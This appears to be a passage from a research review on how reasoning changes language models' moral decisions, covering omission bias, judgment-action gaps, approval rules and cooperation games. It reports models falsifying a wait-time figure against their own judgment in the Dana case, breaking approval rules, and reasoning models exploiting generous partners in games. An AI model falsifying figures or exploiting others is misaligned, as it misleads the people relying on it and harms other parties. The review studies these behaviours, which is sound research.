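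| Give a tentative answer, then imagine the reverse case | 57% | 1% | 42% |

The rise in the last column shows that thinking step by step did more than make the answers random. Extra randomness would have lowered that column, because a model choosing at random would favour the same outcome in both versions only half the time. But part of the omission bias turned into action bias. In Gemma-3-12B, omission bias fell from 55 to 10 per cent while action bias rose from 1 to 23 per cent. Llama-3.1-70B, the most consistent model when it answered at once, became less consistent when it thought step by step, falling from 84 to 75 per cent.

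Telling models to state a principle first looks less effective against omission bias than telling them to think step by step, but only because of Llama-3.1-8B. Stating a principle first raised that model's bias from 49 to 90 per cent. In the other seven models, the bias averaged about 11 per cent with either instruction.

Both instructions that made omission bias worse asked for a tentative answer first. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that starts with "no" then uses its reasoning to justify that answer. This is plausible, but these two instructions also differ from the others in other ways. Giving the same instruction with and without the request for a tentative answer could test the explanation.

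Someone who says no both times may consistently believe that it is wrong to ask for a killing and also wrong to overrule a friend who has already decided on one. Consistency tests of this kind work only if the difference between acting and not acting is morally irrelevant, which many deontologists deny.

### Fit with the model's own judgment

A model may also say that one option is right and then choose another. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested this in *Principled Under Pressure* with cases like that of Dana, who works in a hospital office. Emergency room patients waited 38 minutes on average. The hospital will get a bonus if the average is below 30, and Dana's job depends on the bonus. OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, judged that Dana should report 38 minutes. But when the prompt told the model that it was Dana, it reported 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

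OLMo-3 acted against its own judgment in about one in five of the cases selected for this test. Llama-3.1-8B also did this, while three other models showed no clear sign of it across the full set of cases. One of those three, Tulu 3, starts from the same underlying model as Llama-3.1-8B, so later training must explain the difference between them.

Reblitz-Richardson then gave OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1 up to 512 tokens to reason about what was at stake before they acted. In a comparison condition, the models had the same number of tokens to restate the situation without evaluating it. Reasoning about the stakes made the wrongful option less likely, by 8 percentage points in OLMo-3 and 35 in Llama-3.1. Because the comparison condition also let the models write before acting, the effect seems to come from what they wrote about. In OLMo-3, adding one sentence that named the moral rule at stake produced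 about a third of the effect. (The figures for the two models are not comparable, because OLMo-3 finished its reasoning within the limit in only 8 per cent of runs and Llama-3.1 in 90 per cent.)

The models explained their judgments before giving them, but when they acted without the extra reasoning, they had to reply with a single letter. Part of the original gap between their judgments and actions could therefore come from answering more quickly when they acted. This cannot explain the whole gap, because a gap remained when the models also gave their judgments as single letters.

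*Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports that reasoning makes models more honest. In one case, a manager praises someone for a teammate's work, and the model must either correct the manager or accept the praise. The model answers immediately or after deliberating, and some conditions set the length of the deliberation, from 1 to 64 sentences.

In nearly all cases like Dana's, the option that followed the rule also did less harm. Reblitz-Richardson therefore had Claude and GPT write more cases, and used 264 of them. In each, a written rule requires someone's approval, and waiting for it would let a third party suffer a loss. The agent can follow the rule, openly break it to prevent the loss, or contact the person who gives approval, which follows the rule but happens too late to prevent the loss.

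Reasoning made all three models tested less likely to break the rule. OLMo-3 became 12 percentage points more likely to follow it and let the loss happen. Llama-3.1 mostly moved towards contacting the approver. The largest change was in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which broke the rule to protect the third party in 54 per cent of cases without reasoning and 25 per cent with it. When Reblitz-Richardson asked GPT-OSS-20B separately which option was right, its answer usually matched what it had done after reasoning.

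So reasoning brought this model's actions closer to its own considered judgment, but left third parties worse off. This may still be good behaviour in an AI system. In these cases, breaking the rule is certain to prevent the loss, but a real agent could be wrong about that, and approval rules exist partly to catch such mistakes.

Another experiment suggests that the effect of reasoning depends on the rules a model is given. In *HarvestBench* (2026), agents can pay to avoid driving over animals. Without a moral instruction, models drove over more than 90 per cent of the animals even with reasoning on, and turning reasoning off raised that share by at most 8 percentage points. With a moral instruction, some models spared more animals as they reasoned longer, up to a point. Claude Opus 4.8 spared about the same number however long it reasoned, perhaps because it took the instruction into account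 without much reasoning.

### A conflicting result?

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, seem to have found the opposite of Reblitz-Richardson's result. They asked models for advice on everyday dilemmas. For each dilemma, the model first labelled ten broad values, such as security, tradition and achievement, by whether good advice would encourage, discourage or be neutral towards them. It then gave advice, either at once or after four steps of reasoning, and other language models identified the values that the advice encouraged. The table shows how well the advice matched the labels in 500 dilemmas, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random labels score about 0.30.

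| Model | Advice at once | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |

Reasoning lowered the match in three of the four models. But Rakshit and colleagues count advice as neutral towards any value it doesn't mention. Suppose a model says that good advice would encourage six values, and its advice mentions three of them. The other three count as mismatches, although the advice doesn't discourage them. So a model's score will fall if reasoning leads it to focus on the most important considerations. Something like this may have happened with GPT-4o, whose reasoning often mentioned values such as achievement that its advice then left out.

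The change was also small. Moving one value from "encourage" to "neutral" counts as one step. Across all ten values, GPT-4o's advice was 3.4 steps from its stated values without reasoning and 3.6 steps with it.

Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, and its answers moved towards its own judgment in one and away from its stated values in the other, so differences between models cannot fully explain the different results. Reblitz-Richardson gave the model a few fixed options and an incentive to choose the wrong one, then compared reasoning with another writing task of the same length. Rakshit and colleagues let it write freely and offered no such incentive. They also had no comparison task, so the four-step format itself could have changed the advice, whatever the model reasoned about.

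The results are therefore compatible. After reasoning, a model could more often advise someone to be honest and also mention fewer of the ten values. The results would conflict if reasoning made a model less likely to give the advice it had already said was right, but neither study tested this.

### Results for others

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested whether reasoning makes models less cooperative. Each model played 100 single-round public goods games with three other players, and in each game it either contributed all its points or kept them. The table shows how often each model contributed.

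| Without reasoning | Contributed | With reasoning | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | DeepSeek-R1 | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 93% |

Other players earned much less when the reasoning models kept their points. In a ten-round version, groups of four copies of GPT-4o averaged 3,932 points, and groups of four copies of o1 averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by taking advantage of GPT-4o's contributions, but the more copies of o1 a group contained, the less the group earned.

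However, only the last row of the table compares one model in two settings, and the difference there is 6 percentage points. Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o reason in steps, and its contributions fell from 96 per cent to 33 per cent with 15 steps. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and one set ended with an instruction to "ensure self-interest", so the model may have become selfish because it was following that instruction.

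Later studies with newer models have not found that reasoning generally lowers cooperation. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time, and its thinking version 26.5 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5's rates with and without thinking differed by only half a percentage point. Cooperation varied far more between models, from 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent in Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer explained more of the variation than whether it could reason. But the models without thinking could still do some reasoning in their visible answers, so the true effect of reasoning may be somewhat larger.

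de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had models play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against programmed partners. Three reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, cooperated between 52 and 57 per cent of the time. Three older models without reasoning ranged from 43 to 57 per cent. The reasoning models cooperated in 91 per cent of rounds with generous partners and 18 per cent with exploitative ones.

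Even a selfish player would cooperate with a generous partner while more rounds remain. The last round is more revealing because the partner can no longer respond. With generous partners, Claude always cooperated in the last round, GPT-5.2 never did, and Gemini's choice depended on the partner's reputation and facial expressions. All three could reason, so reasoning alone does not determine whether a model takes advantage of a partner who can't retaliate.

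de Melo and colleagues also used a game in which cooperating always earns a player more. The older models cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time, so they had often misunderstood the game, while the reasoning models always cooperated. Some of the generosity of older models in other games may have come from similar misunderstandings. If so, a model that reasons may become less generous simply because it now understands the rules. de Melo and colleagues caution that the two groups differ in much besides reasoning, and a test that changed only the reasoning setting would be more informative.

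Li and Shirado named their study after the finding that people give more when they have to decide quickly. That effect also shrank or disappeared in larger experiments. The best current evidence is that reasoning by itself has little effect on how much language models cooperate, and that training and instructions matter much more.

### Do models reason longer about harder cases?

One reason to let a model decide how long to reason is that it might reason longer about the cases that need it. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) tested this with decisions about which online posts to remove. The cases had no correct answer, and the researchers decided in advance which ones would be difficult. Models reasoned longer about the difficult cases, which people also find harder. The researchers acknowledge that this could be a habit from training, in which difficult problems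 came with longer worked answers. Even so, the habit would be useful if it led models to reason longer when a case required it.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) concludes that models do not adapt their reasoning to the case. It scored models' explanations of six dilemmas by stage of moral development, and the average varied only from 5.28 for a case about stolen food to 5.61 for a trolley problem. But these scores measure what kind of reasons a model gives, not how many it considers or how long it takes. A model could appeal to the same general principles in all six cases and still reason ten times as long about one of them.

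None of this shows that models reason longer when more is at stake. Choosing between two patients with almost equally strong claims is hard, but the wrong choice is only slightly worse than the right one. Whether to treat a patient who has stopped breathing is an easy decision with very high stakes. To test whether models respond to difficulty, stakes or both, researchers could write cases that vary the two separately and count the reasoning tokens for each combination. They would have to compare the counts within one model, because the models in Madur's experiment differed greatly in how long they reasoned about the same cases.

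### When to stop

Caldarella and colleagues could identify the best stopping point only because they had the correct answers. They also tried ordinary methods of stopping early, which cut verbose overthinking by up to half but did not reduce harmful overthinking. Zhou and colleagues looked for warning signs in mathematical reasoning, including words like "wait", falling confidence and repeated changes of answer. These signs are harder to interpret in ethics, where a model may change its answer twice because its reasoning is becoming confused or because it now takes into account a patient it had left out.

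A practical rule for when a model should reason at length about a moral case could rely on consistency instead of an answer key. The user first asks for a quick answer to each of two versions of the case, like the two versions of the deer story. If the answers favour the same outcome, the model stops. If they don't, it reasons at length about both versions. Suppose a quick answer takes 10 tokens and a reasoned one takes 500. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, quick answers were inconsistent in about 36 per cent of cases. At that rate, the rule would use about 20 + 0.36 × 1,000 = 380 tokens per case, compared with 1,000 for reasoning about both versions of every case.

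Skipping further reasoning when two quick answers agree saves computation, but it is risky because both answers can be bad. When much is at stake, it would make sense to let the model reason even if its quick answers agree, as long as there is time and the reasoning could change the decision. If the answers still conflict after a set number of tokens, more of the same reasoning may not help, and the model should say that it is undecided or refer the case to a person. In an emergency, it also needs a safe default for when nobody is available.

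What the model reasons about needs as much care as how long it reasons. In several of these experiments, a short instruction changed the answers, while longer reasoning often made little difference. The instruction should probably not ask for a tentative answer first. It should also ask who would be harmed if the model followed the relevant rule. The consistency check would miss this harm in the cases about written approval, because a model that always waits for approval gives the same answer however the question is worded, and the third party suffers the loss every time.
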